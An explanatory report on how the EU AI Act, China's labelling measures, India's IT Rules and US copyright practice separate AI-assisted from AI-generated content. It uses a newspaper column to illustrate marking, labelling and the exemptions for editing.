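# Where regulators draw the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated content

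## What depends on the line, and the kinds of AI help in dispute

Laws, technical standards and platform policies in many countries impose duties on content generated by artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them exempt content that a person has made with AI's help. The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, covers content that an AI system has "generated or manipulated", where "manipulated" means altered from existing content. The Act has no category for AI-assisted work, but its exemptions include one for systems that help with standard editing. Amazon does have such a category, and requires authors who publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated text, images and translations but not AI-assisted work.

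Producing one newspaper column can involve most of the disputed kinds of AI help. For example, a staff journalist at a European newspaper drafts a 900-word health column, accepting some of her word processor's autocomplete suggestions. She then has an AI system correct the grammar, rewrite two paragraphs, translate the column into a second language and write a short summary for the top. An editor checks the result. An AI tool removes a passer-by from the photo that runs beside the column.

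The AI contributes something different at each step. Autocomplete suggests words, and the journalist chooses which to use. Grammar correction makes surface changes to sentences she has already written. The two rewritten paragraphs make her points in sentences that are largely the AI's. Translation replaces every word of the column but, if it is good, keeps the meaning. The summary adds perhaps sixty words she didn't write, and some readers will read it instead of the column. The editor adds a judgement and possibly no words. The photo edit removes something from a record of a real scene. A regulator who counted words would rank the translation among the most AI-generated steps, while one who cared about meaning would rank it among the least, next to the grammar check.

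### What follows from calling the column AI-generated

Four consequences can follow. One is a machine-readable mark, a sign that software can find and extract without human help. It may be metadata attached to a file or a watermark inside the content. In text, a watermark is usually a slight statistical bias in the words the model produces. The company behind the AI system must add the mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark does not satisfy Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the transparency duties, unless the company also gives people a means of detecting it. A reader of the health column would notice the mark only if she ran the text through such a detector. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text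 from its model Claude.

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, and for the column it would be the newspaper's responsibility. The duty to label is much narrower than the duty to mark. It covers deep fakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real things and would falsely seem authentic) and text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which the European Commission says include public health. An AI-generated fantasy novel therefore needs a mark but no label. The newspaper could not replace the label with the mark or with a line in its website's terms of use, because readers must be able to perceive the disclosure without any tool or special effort. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary set of measures that independent experts drafted to help companies comply, includes an optional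 EU icon for labelling.

The newspaper may also lose copyright in part of the column. In the United States, copyright protects only human authorship, and since March 2023 the Copyright Office has told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material in a work and leave it out of their claim, unless the amount is trivial. The owner might be unable to stop a rival site from copying the machine-written summary, but would still hold rights in the journalist's own paragraphs. In the EU, the European Commission states that labelling a deep fake does not in itself affect whether it qualifies for copyright protection.

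Finally, whoever uploads the work may have to declare it to the platform. In China this is a legal duty. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI labeling measures and mandatory national standards take effect September 1* (2025), a law firm's summary, says users must declare AI-generated content of their own accord and apply the platform's labelling function. The newspaper would have to do this if it posted the translated column on a Chinese platform. Elsewhere the duty often comes from the platform's own terms, as with Amazon's rule for authors or YouTube's requirement that uploaders disclose realistic altered or synthetic video.

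In the EU, a company that breaches the marking and labelling rules in Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper with a turnover of €4 million would risk a fine of at most €120,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

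### Providers, deployers and everyone else

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Providers mark content and deployers label it. The companies behind the chatbot and the photo tool are providers if they offer those systems in the EU, even if their offices are elsewhere. The newspaper that uses the systems is the deployer.

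The journalist is neither, because employees who act on their employer's instructions do not count as separate deployers. A freelancer who used AI on the newspaper's behalf and under its control would not count as one either. If the journalist wrote the column as a hobby for an unpaid blog, she would have no duty to label it, although the provider would still have to mark its system's output. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says regular economic benefit is enough to make such a person a deployer, so she would become one if the blog brought in steady income.

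A freelancer who writes the column unasked and then sells it is harder to classify. The European Commission ties a deployer's "authority" to deciding why and how to use AI. It does not treat a company that commissions an advertisement as a deployer if the agency alone decides how to use AI in making it. By the same reasoning, the freelancer would have to label her rewritten paragraphs, and the newspaper would have to label only AI text of its own, such as a summary generated by its web desk. The Commission encourages others who distribute content professionally to tell their audiences where it came from, but the AI Act does not require them to.

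One organisation can hold both roles. A newspaper that built its own summarising tool and put it into service under its own name would be responsible for both the mark and the label, as would one that retrained an existing system on its archive and renamed it. A social network that only carries the column has neither role. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out that a platform does not become a deployer by displaying a label.

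Chinese regulators, unlike the EU, make service providers responsible for both the mark, which they call an "implicit label", and the visible notice, which they call an "explicit label". According to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content*, the companies that the rules cover must put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead or confuse the public. The first visible notice on the column could therefore be the chatbot company's responsibility in China, whereas in the EU it is the newspaper's.

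### Rules about the tool and rules about the finished work

Providers of AI tools must have the marking technology in place by the time a system goes on the market, when they cannot know whether a given paragraph will be published in a newspaper, sent in a private letter or discarded. Labelling applies to a finished publication, and by then somebody knows the subject, the audience and who checked the text. This is why the exemption for human review applies only to labelling. An editor's check can relieve a newspaper of the label, but it does not relieve the chatbot company of the mark.

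The two kinds of rule overlap in practice. Many AI systems can both fix a comma and write an essay, so the European Commission applies even the marking rule output by output. The provider need not mark the column after a minor correction, but must mark a summary that the same chatbot produces. Content that mixes AI output with human material still counts as synthetic, so the chatbot company could not avoid the rule by arguing that the journalist wrote most of the 900 words.

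Lawmakers can also describe the tool broadly or narrowly, or leave it out. China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis" listed six categories of technology. In the 2025 Measures, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, regulators dropped the list and covered any information "generated or synthesised using AI technology". The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lists steps that very large platforms may take to reduce the risks they pose to society. One is to put prominent markings on realistic but false images, audio and video, whatever people used to make them. If a retoucher had painted the passer-by out by hand, the AI Act would not apply to the photo, but the Digital Services Act would apply just as it does to an AI edit.

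### The main instruments and their dates

| Date | Where | Instrument | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | US | State laws on deceptive election media | Deep fakes of candidates |
| January 2022 | Industry | C2PA specification 1.0, from a coalition of technology and media companies | Signed provenance metadata |
| January 2023 | China | Deep synthesis provisions in force | Labels for listed technologies |
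| March 2023 | US | Copyright Office registration guidance | AI-generated material in applications |
| 2023 | Industry | Guidance on synthetic media from IPTC, the news industry's metadata body | Codes for how an image came about |
| September 2023 | Industry | Amazon's Kindle publishing rules | Authors' declarations |
| March 2024 | Industry | YouTube's disclosure rule | Uploaders' declarations |
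| September 2024 | US | California AI Transparency Act signed (start later set for 2 August 2026) | Marks and labels from large providers |
| January 2025 | US | Copyright Office report on copyrightability | Human authorship |
| 1 September 2025 | China | Labelling Measures and national standard GB 45438-2025 in force | Explicit and implicit labels |
| 10 June 2026 | EU | Code of Practice | Voluntary measures for marking and labelling |
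| 20 July 2026 | EU | Commission guidelines on Article 50 | Interpretation of the transparency duties |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Article 50 of the AI Act applies | Marking and labelling |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | End of the transitional period for marking | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |

The labelling rule has applied in full since 2 August 2026, as has the marking rule for any generative system that came on the market on or after that day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI for short, gave providers of older systems four more months to comply with the marking rule. Jarovsky (2026) noted on 2 December, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, that this period had ended. Between August and December, the newspaper could therefore already owe readers a label for text that its chatbot supplier did not yet have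 to mark. Reed Smith lists a further deadline of 2 February 2027, by which providers must implement an interoperable way of detecting watermarks.

The cut-off also applies to the publication date for text but to the generation date for deep fakes. A column that a journalist completed using AI in July 2026 and a newspaper printed in September falls under the labelling rule. A deep fake image generated in July does not, whenever it is published.

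Much of the detail in the EU comes from documents that do not bind courts. The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The code is voluntary. On 8 and 9 July 2026 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for showing compliance. This makes dealing with the authorities more predictable for signatories, but signing does not conclusively prove that a company has complied.

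### Five tests

Rule-makers have drawn the line with five tests, and many rules combine several of them. The first is how much AI changed the content. The EU, for example, exempts standard editing and alterations that are not substantial. The second is which tool made the content, as in China, where the rules cover whatever AI has generated or synthesised. The third is whether people would be misled, which is central to the EU's definition of a deep fake and to American laws on election media. The fourth is whether a person reviewed the work, which can exempt EU publishers from labelling text. The fifth is whether a person authored the work, which decides copyright in the United States.

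Each test depends on different evidence, held by different people. To judge how much AI changed in the health column, an authority would have to compare the journalist's draft with the printed version, and she may not have kept the draft. She and the software companies each hold part of the record of which tools she used. Whether the photo misleads anyone depends on its readers and on what the passer-by was doing there. The editor can say what the check involved, if the newspaper keeps notes. Authorship depends on the journalist's choices of wording and arrangement, few of which anyone could reconstruct from the printed page.

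## The EU rule on editing: when a change is substantial

The extent of AI's changes matters most under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark their systems' output. Under the European Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), this duty depends on four conditions. The tool must be an AI system as the Act defines one. It must be able to generate or manipulate synthetic content. The content must be audio, image, video or text, a list the Commission treats as complete, and no exemption may apply. The chatbot that worked on the health column easily meets the first three conditions, so which parts of its work need a mark depends on the exemptions.

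### Generated, manipulated and mixed content

Generation means making synthetic material, such as an image or a song, usually from a person's prompt. Manipulation means altering existing content, whether a person or another AI system made it. The provider has the same duty to mark the output in both cases, so the distinction seldom matters. The summary of the column, for example, is new text made from old text and needs a mark either way. The distinction does matter for the editing exemptions, which require existing material and so don't cover a request to write from scratch 900 words on sleeping in hot weather.

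The rule covers more than general-purpose chatbots. The law firm Paul, Weiss says it may apply to a single-purpose tool such as a voice cloner. AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, are covered when they present text, images or sound to people. Their web requests and internal reasoning do not need marks.

The European Commission counts AI content as synthetic even if a person made part of it. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the marking requirement by adding a sentence of their own.

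The guidelines set no minimum share of AI material, so the result can depend on how a journalist uses the chatbot. If she pastes in two paragraphs of a 900-word column and copies the new versions back, the provider marks only those paragraphs. If she pastes in the whole column and asks for it back with the same two paragraphs rewritten, the output is the whole column, and all of it counts as mixed synthetic content, even though the printed column could be identical.

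Some outputs fall outside Article 50(2) regardless of editing. The rule doesn't cover systems that create nothing, such as a music service that only selects and ranks existing songs, a smart meter that records electricity use, or an internal tool that extracts and structures data without summarising it. It also excludes source code and programmers' comments in it, messages that only machines read, and very short outputs such as single words. In film, game and advertising production, only the final output needs a mark. The same guidelines exempt strictly technical material, such as engineering designs, if a limited group of professionals uses it and the company has safeguards to keep it inside the organisation.

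### Two exemptions with the same threshold

The Act lifts the duty "to the extent" that a system helps with standard editing or makes no substantial change to "the input data provided by the deployer" or its semantics (its meaning), according to the text reproduced in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. A separate exemption, unrelated to editing, covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

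The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. This includes removing obvious errors, fitting the content to a layout or to accessibility requirements, and following the customs of a trade. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content, for example by restructuring it, in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

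An alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its semantics. The guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement that takes into account the format, the type of media, the style, and any changes that affect "meaning, style or intent". The definition of standard editing uses the same phrase, and an overview table early in the guidelines lists the two exemptions as one.

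The exemptions for standard editing and insubstantial alterations apply different tests. Standard editing must prepare content for publication or distribution and add no new content. For insubstantial alterations, the purpose does not matter, and the test only compares the input with the output. This difference helps explain some of the Commission's examples. Filling in the edges of a picture to fit a new aspect ratio creates pixels that the camera never recorded, so it is hard to call standard editing, but it may leave the picture's meaning intact.

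A strict reading of the Act would exempt much less than the Commission does. A system is exempt only if it does not substantially alter the input data or the semantics, and the guidelines repeat that a significant change to either rules out the exemption. Colourising a black-and-white photograph changes the value of almost every pixel, and translation replaces nearly every word. The Commission exempts both, so in practice it gives far more weight to meaning than to the amount of data changed. A court could give more weight to the words "input data".

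The phrase "provided by the deployer" is also awkward, because someone who asks a chatbot to correct a private letter is not a deployer. The guidelines address this only implicitly, by exempting minor alterations of "input data" without specifying who supplied it.

### What changed between May and July

The consultation ran from 8 May to 3 June, according to the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026). The table compares the examples in that draft with the ones the Commission settled on in July.

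| What the AI does | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Exempt | Exempt |
| Polishes style slightly | Not mentioned | Exempt if substance, meaning, style and messaging stay the same |
| Paraphrases or rewrites text | Not mentioned | Mark if style, structure and meaning change |
| Summarises text | Mark | Mark |
| Translates text | Mark | Exempt |
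| Reduces noise | Exempt | Exempt |
| Colourises a black-and-white image | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurs faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Deletes or obscures a background | Mark | Exempt |
| Removes an object or person | Mark | Mark if meaning and substance change |
| Makes extreme colour or contrast changes | Mark | Mark if meaning, intent and messaging change |
| Alters body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |

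The draft and final versions define the two exemptions in nearly the same words, yet translation, colourising, face blurring and background deletion all moved from one side to the other. The European Commission says that comments on the draft informed the final text, but it doesn't explain any of these moves in its section on exemptions. If the same definition can support opposite answers on colourising, the outcome depends mostly on the examples, and a provider whose product is not among them has little guidance.

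The Commission also made the rule on deleting objects conditional. In May, deleting any object visible in the original file required a mark, but in July it did so only if the removal changed the content's meaning and substance. The final text drops the word "limited" from the exemptions for lightening, darkening and sharpening. These changes exempt more kinds of editing and leave more to the judgement of whoever applies the rule. In May, the law firm Covington (2026) correctly listed colourising among the changes that needed marking, but a company that followed its summary would have had to revise its plans within weeks.

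Some of the moves are easy to defend. Newspapers blur faces to protect children and witnesses, and a mark would have grouped those pictures with fabricated ones. Colourising is harder to defend because the system has to guess colours that the film never recorded, and a viewer may take the colour of a uniform or a flag as historical fact. The final text exempts colourising without conditions, but it requires a mark on other pictures if their colours are changed enough to alter the meaning. The exemption covers only the provider's mark. Whether a newspaper must label a colourised picture as a deep fake depends on whether the picture would mislead people.

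### Polishing style without changing it

The new example on style is the hardest to reconcile with the definitions. Minor stylistic polishing is exempt only if it does not change the text's style, and editing that affects style goes beyond standard editing. Taken literally, the exemption would cover only stylistic edits that have no effect on style.

Suppose the journalist's draft of the health column contains the sentence "There are a lot of people who are finding that they can't sleep when it's hot", and the chatbot changes it to "Many people find they can't sleep when it's hot." The new sentence makes the same claim in nine words instead of sixteen. Most editors would call that a minor polish, though the sentence has lost its chatty tone. If the chatbot had written "Hot nights are stealing our sleep", the point would be much the same, but the voice would no longer be the journalist's.

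"Style" can sensibly be read as the overall voice of a text, which tightening a sentence doesn't change. On that reading, the nine-word version is exempt, and the line about stolen sleep needs a mark because it replaces the writer's voice. The word "minor" supports this reading, but the guidelines don't define how much change is minor, and people will disagree about edits that fall between the two versions.

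The definition refers to "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style should be enough by itself. But the paraphrasing example describes rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that all three must change. The line about stolen sleep changes the style completely and the meaning hardly at all, so it would need a mark under the definition and possibly none under the example. The definition should carry more weight, since the examples illustrate it, but a provider that wants to mark less could reasonably cite the example.

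Counting words would not settle these cases. Shortening the original sentence removed nine of its sixteen words and affected its meaning very little. If the chatbot then changed "Many" to "Most" in the resulting nine-word sentence, that one word would affect the meaning by turning an observation into a claim about the majority.

One argument for including style in the test is that the duty is meant to let people check where content came from, and when AI has rewritten every sentence in its own style, the wording comes from the AI even if the ideas don't. But including style would most affect people who need help with wording. If a Polish doctor writes a leaflet in awkward English and asks a chatbot to make it read naturally, the chatbot might rephrase every line and keep every medical point, and the provider would probably have to mark the result. If she wrote the leaflet in Polish and had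 the same chatbot translate it, the output would be exempt, although she would have chosen none of the English words.

### Removing the passer-by

Using AI to remove a passer-by from the photo beside the health column falls between two of the Commission's examples, because the passer-by is both a person and in the background. Deleting a background is exempt, but removing a person requires a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture.

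Suppose a newspaper column runs with a photo of a man fanning himself on a park bench, and an AI tool has removed a passer-by from the background. The removal looks exempt, because nothing in the column depends on who was walking behind him. If the same photo ran with a report on whether people were obeying a curfew, how empty the park was would be evidence, and the same edit would change what the picture showed.

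The provider sees the picture and the instruction but usually not the headline, caption or article, which the newspaper may not have written yet. Since the duty to mark arises when the system produces the output, the provider must either judge from the picture alone or treat every removal of a person as substantial. Treating every removal as substantial is simpler and avoids the risk of omitting a required mark. It also brings back much of the May draft, under which every such removal needed a mark.

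### What a provider has to sort

The marking rule applies to each output separately, so a company cannot exempt its chatbot by calling it a writing assistant. The phrase "to the extent" in the Act supports this reading. A chatbot that corrects a letter for one user and writes a speech for the next therefore needs some way to tell the two outputs apart.

Separate buttons make this easier, because a provider can leave the results of "fix spelling" unmarked and mark those of "summarise". Eye-Able, which makes accessibility software, has published a classification of its own functions along these lines. It treats reading a text aloud without changes as exempt because the meaning stays the same. That is open to argument, since reading aloud turns text into synthetic audio and the Commission includes format and type of media among the factors to weigh. The Commission's guidelines exempt speech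 tools that help people with disabilities to communicate and require a mark for realistic speech in a specific person's voice, but an ordinary read-aloud voice fits neither category.

The rule is harder to apply to an open chat box, where a user who pastes in a page and types "make this better" might get back two corrected commas or an entirely new page. The provider can't tell which from the request, so it has to compare the output with the input. Software can count changed words, but as the "Many" and "Most" example shows, the count is a poor guide to whether the meaning changed. A second AI model could judge whether the meaning or style had changed, but it would sometimes be wrong.

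A provider can attach metadata to a text after comparing it with the user's original, but a statistical watermark has to be added while the model is generating the text, before there is a finished version to compare. The provider could generate the text without a watermark, check it, and generate it again with one if the change was substantial, though this takes more computing and slows the reply. It could also watermark everything in the open chat and offer a separate correction mode without watermarks. Light edits are less of a problem because a model that mostly copies the user's sentences has few word choices to make, so the watermark leaves little statistical trace.

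Companies that build on someone else's model have less control over marking. The European Commission lets them rely on marks the model's maker has already added, but they must still be able to show that they comply. If the model watermarks all its text, a small firm that sells a grammar checker based on it will pass on marks the law doesn't require.

The guidelines do not explicitly forbid marking exempt content, so a cautious provider might mark everything. That would make the marks weaker evidence that content is AI-generated or manipulated. For example, a detector could report a student's essay as AI-generated after a spelling check. The guidelines also require marking and detection to be reliable, meaning that they accurately distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. A provider that marked every spelling correction would have trouble meeting that requirement.

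A provider will need to be able to explain whatever method it chooses. The law firm PLMJ notes that signatories to the EU's voluntary code are expected to document in general terms how they comply, and that this expectation varies with company size. A market surveillance authority investigating unmarked paragraphs would probably start with that documentation, since it could not easily find out what the user had originally typed.

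Even careful sorting leaves gaps, because the provider compares one input with one output. If the journalist asked for a slight polish ten times in a row, using each result as the next input, every change might be minor, but the tenth version could bear little resemblance to her draft. The guidelines do not specify whether small changes are counted together. A provider could compare the latest version with the first one in the same conversation, but not if she moved between tools.

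The same limit applies to text that was AI-generated from the start. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph, its provider marks it, and a user then runs it through another company's grammar checker. Because the checker makes only minor changes, its provider does not have to mark the output. Providers also do not have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. The original watermark may survive a light correction, but metadata attached to a file is lost if the user copies only the text.

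### India's list of routine edits

The Indian government wrote the exempt kinds of editing into the rule itself. In February 2026 it amended the Information Technology Rules, which govern online platforms and other intermediaries. *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India* (Kumar, 2026) describes this as the first explicit treatment of AI-generated and altered media in Indian law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the amendments cover audio and visual material created or altered by computer that appears real and portrays people or events as indistinguishable from actual ones. AI-generated text is outside the definition, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so the difficulty over style does not arise for written columns.

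King Stubb & Kasiva's *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026) lists the exempt kinds of good-faith editing: formatting, enhancement, technical corrections, colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the editing must be routine or in good faith, and of a kind "that does not materially distort or misrepresent". Another Mondaq article names two further exclusions, one for preparing documents and educational or research materials and one for improving accessibility, clarity and discoverability. India added the exclusions for routine and good-faith uses after comments on an October 2025 draft, according to a third Mondaq article, so both the EU and India made more room for ordinary editing after consulting the public.

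India's list makes easy cases quicker to decide, because a company that compresses video or removes background hiss can find its operation named in binding rules. The EU's examples are more detailed, but they appear in guidelines that do not bind courts. However, the Commission could move four operations from one side of the line to the other in under eleven weeks, whereas the Indian government would have to amend its rules to do the same.

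The list helps much less with difficult edits, because a named operation is exempt only if it does not distort. "Enhancement" could describe sharpening a blurred face or making a politician look ill. It is unclear whether colourising counts as colour adjustment, a question the EU guidelines answer directly. A Mondaq article on the final rules concludes that "routine editing" remains open to interpretation, particularly for satire, parody and artistic work. The Indian government has since clarified that technical changes need no label if they involve no misrepresentation, according to Gupta (2026) in *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules*, but this restates the test and does not explain how to apply it.

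Good faith also depends on the person who made the edit, so it can't be determined from the file or the tool. India's list does not explicitly include removing the passer-by, so the newspaper would have to argue that this was a routine edit or an enhancement, made in good faith, that did not distort the scene. If the newspaper posted the photo on an Indian platform, the platform might have to judge that claim while knowing less about the original scene than the newspaper did.

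## China's rule: labels for content that AI has generated or synthesised

China's labelling rules list the kinds of AI service they cover and, unlike India's, contain no exemption for editing. The main text is the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with three other agencies in March 2025. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, that specifies the form of the labels.

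The Measures define covered content broadly, including text and virtual scenes, and set no minimum share of AI material. A health column with one AI-written paragraph therefore contains covered content, as does one written entirely by AI. However, the rules bind only certain companies, and only some of those companies' services need a visible label.

The Measures bind platforms and app stores as well as the AI companies that label content and the users who declare it. Social networks and other platforms must check what users upload. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check their labelling documents. The standard treats a company as a generating company only if it serves the public, so a newspaper that built a summarising tool for its own staff would probably not have to label the tool's output. Under the AI Act, the same newspaper would be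 both provider and deployer.

### Visible labels and hidden ones

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* includes the full standard in English. A visible label on text must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for generation or synthesis, or it can be a superscript "AI". On an image, the lettering must be at an edge or corner and at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A video must show the label on its opening frame for at least two seconds at normal speed. Audio must include a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". In a chat window, a line of text that stays on the screen is enough.

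Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained some of these choices in a February 2026 article, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He wrote that labels interrupt readers and listeners more than viewers, so the drafters modelled the small superscript on marks such as "TM" and kept the audio signal short.

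The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). It records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it and which platform distributed it, along with each one's reference number for the content. Companies can use two reserved entries for security, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering. The file keeps only one copy of the label and only the latest platform's details, which Yu presented as a way to hold down costs. Watermarks inside the content are optional.

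Neither the visible label nor the metadata can show how much the AI did. The visible label must refer to generation or synthesis, and the standard has no alternative wording for content that AI has edited. The metadata entry called "Label" takes one of three values: 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if a platform suspects that it is. These values describe how certain it is that AI generated the content, so if a provider labels both a column that AI wrote and one in which AI moved a few commas, they carry the same value.

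Users can ask a provider for output without a visible label, but the hidden label is still required. China lets the provider agree if its service agreement makes clear that the user must then do the labelling, and if the provider keeps logs for at least six months. The journalist could get a summary without a visible label for her page layout, but she would have to declare that it was AI-generated if she posted it on a Chinese platform.

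### Where a threshold enters

The Measures require a visible label only from services that fall under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Chinese central government's earlier *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for AI techniques that create text, images, sound or virtual scenes. Article 17 lists five kinds of service "which might cause confusion or mislead the public".

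| Kind of service | What the wording requires of an edit |
|---|---|
| Smart dialogue and smart writing that "simulate natural persons to generate or edit texts" | No minimum |
| Voice synthesis and imitation | Significant change to features that identify a person |
| Face generation, face swapping, and manipulation of faces or gestures | Significant change to features that identify a person |
| Realistic immersive scenes | No minimum |
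| Any other service | Must have functions that "generate or significantly alter information content" |

Providers of all other deep synthesis services need only offer a labelling function and remind users that they may use it. Chinese law therefore has a lighter tier of duties, and the word "significantly" helps determine which services fall into it.

Article 17's "significantly" resembles the EU's "substantially", but it applies to a service's functions. The European Commission instead compares each output with what the user put in. On this reading of Article 17, a tool that can rewrite a page is a service with functions that significantly alter content, even when it only fixes a typing error, so the provider never has to measure the edit.

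GB 45438-2025 repeats the list in an annex of typical cases and adds three more, for services that generate images, audio and video. The annex is informative, meaning companies need not follow it, but it is good evidence of what the drafters expected. They kept the words "generate or edit text" without adding "significantly" before "edit".

### Grammar correction and polishing

Whether a corrected text needs a visible label depends largely on the product that corrected it. The rules don't cover a traditional spellchecker, because it looks words up in a dictionary and doesn't create text with a generative algorithm. A chatbot is a smart dialogue service, so it falls under the first item on the list, which covers edits of any size.

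It is harder to tell whether a dedicated writing tool built on a language model must label its output. The 2022 Provisions cover polishing tools because the Chinese central government lists "text style conversion" as an example of deep synthesis technology. These tools need a visible label if they are "smart writing" services that simulate a person, or if they can otherwise significantly alter content. A checker that can only correct agreement and punctuation probably doesn't need a label, but one that can also make text more persuasive probably does. The same corrected comma could then be labelled if it came from a chatbot but not if it came from a basic checker.

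A provider could also argue that correcting someone's grammar misleads nobody, so the opening condition of Article 17 is not met. This argument is sensible for a narrow tool but weak for a chatbot, because the condition concerns what the service "might" do, and a chatbot can write an entire article under a person's name.

The threshold for the hidden label is even lower. The Measures refer to Article 16 of the 2022 Provisions, under which providers must attach a technical mark to content that users have "produced or edited". Article 16 sets no condition about significant change or misleading anyone. If the journalist exported her column from an AI grammar checker as a document, the file would need the metadata, unless a regulator accepted that a corrected human text is not "generated" content. The Measures leave room for that reading, but Article 16 weighs against it.

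Official explanations do little to settle whether text that AI has only corrected or polished needs a label. Yu's article covers the system's reasons, costs and results but doesn't discuss correction or polishing, and the further practice guides he announced concern AI agents and digital humans. The clearest reassurance is in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on the state news site China.com.cn. In it, Zhang Xiaowen (2026) wrote that compulsory labels are aimed at malicious fakery and infringement for profit, not at normal creative work with AI's help. However, Zhang was defending new rules on short videos, and a commentary cannot create an exemption. The text of the rule covers more people than those Zhang described as its targets.

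The user's duty to declare AI-generated content has no threshold. Platforms must prompt users to declare whether a post "includes" such content, and Article 17 does not apply to that question. A writer who used AI to smooth two sentences has to decide for herself whether those sentences are now generated. If she declares them, a notice appears beside the post, but if she doesn't, she could be accused of concealment, so a cautious writer will declare more than she needs to.

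### Three findings a platform can make

When someone uploads a post, the platform must check the evidence in a set order. The Chinese central government prescribes a different notice for each result.

| What the platform has | Notice beside the post | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
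| No hidden label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In each case the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata.

The rule gives a user's declaration less weight than metadata. If the journalist declares that a chatbot wrote the summary, readers learn only that it "may" be AI-generated. This ranking makes sense for files, since a user could make a false declaration, but it suits text badly. Most people post text by pasting it into a box, which leaves the metadata behind, so platforms will rarely be able to confirm that a written post is AI-generated. The label will usually depend on whether the author declares the use of AI or the platform suspects it.

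Companies and officials disagree about whether a platform must look for AI content. Alibaba Cloud, which sells detection services, tells customers in *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* that online services must detect such content as well as label it. Yu wrote that the system does not make detection mandatory, because platforms differ in their ability to do it, and relies on users' declarations and any traces platforms identify. His account fits the rule's wording better, because a platform has to post a "suspected" notice only when it has found such traces.

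Pressure from regulators has narrowed the gap in practice. Douyin, Weibo, Xiaohongshu and other large platforms have improved their detection systems and enlarged their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, according to the CAC, as reported in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These databases don't help platforms detect text that AI has polished.

### When the suspicion is wrong

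Suppose the journalist writes a post entirely herself, in the even, tidy style that detection software often flags as AI. The platform detects what it believes are traces of AI and adds the "suspected" notice. Platforms add this notice only when the user hasn't declared the content as AI-generated, so it may also suggest that she hid something. The Measures don't set a minimum confidence level for the platform's finding, or require the platform to show her the evidence or hear from her before adding the notice.

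A writer whose post is wrongly labelled as AI-generated has two possible remedies. The 2022 Provisions require deep synthesis providers to run a channel for user appeals, publish the procedure and its time limits, and report the outcome. Large platforms that offer their own AI tools count as providers, but the duty may not cover an appeal over a post that she wrote without those tools. A small forum with no AI tools is not obviously covered. The Measures also forbid anyone to harm others' lawful rights "through the improper labeling" of content. That gives her a legal argument but no procedure for getting the label removed, and other laws set the penalties.

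A successful appeal might not correct every copy of a file. The platform writes its finding into the metadata, so an illustration that one site wrongly suspected of being AI-generated could carry the value 3, meaning "suspected", to the next site. The Measures don't specify what the second platform should do with that hidden label. The artist could strip the metadata, since the Measures prohibit only malicious deletion, but she would have to persuade an investigator that her motives were good. To show that she made the illustration herself, she would need drafts or layered working files, which honest artists have no particular reason to keep.

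### Practice and enforcement

Yu reports that four months after the rules took effect, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major generating services had labelled more than 150 billion items, while Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other distributing platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. That is about one notice for every 680 labelled items. Much of the difference must come from chatbot answers that nobody posted, but some will come from text that lost its label on the way to a platform. The totals don't show how much each accounts for.

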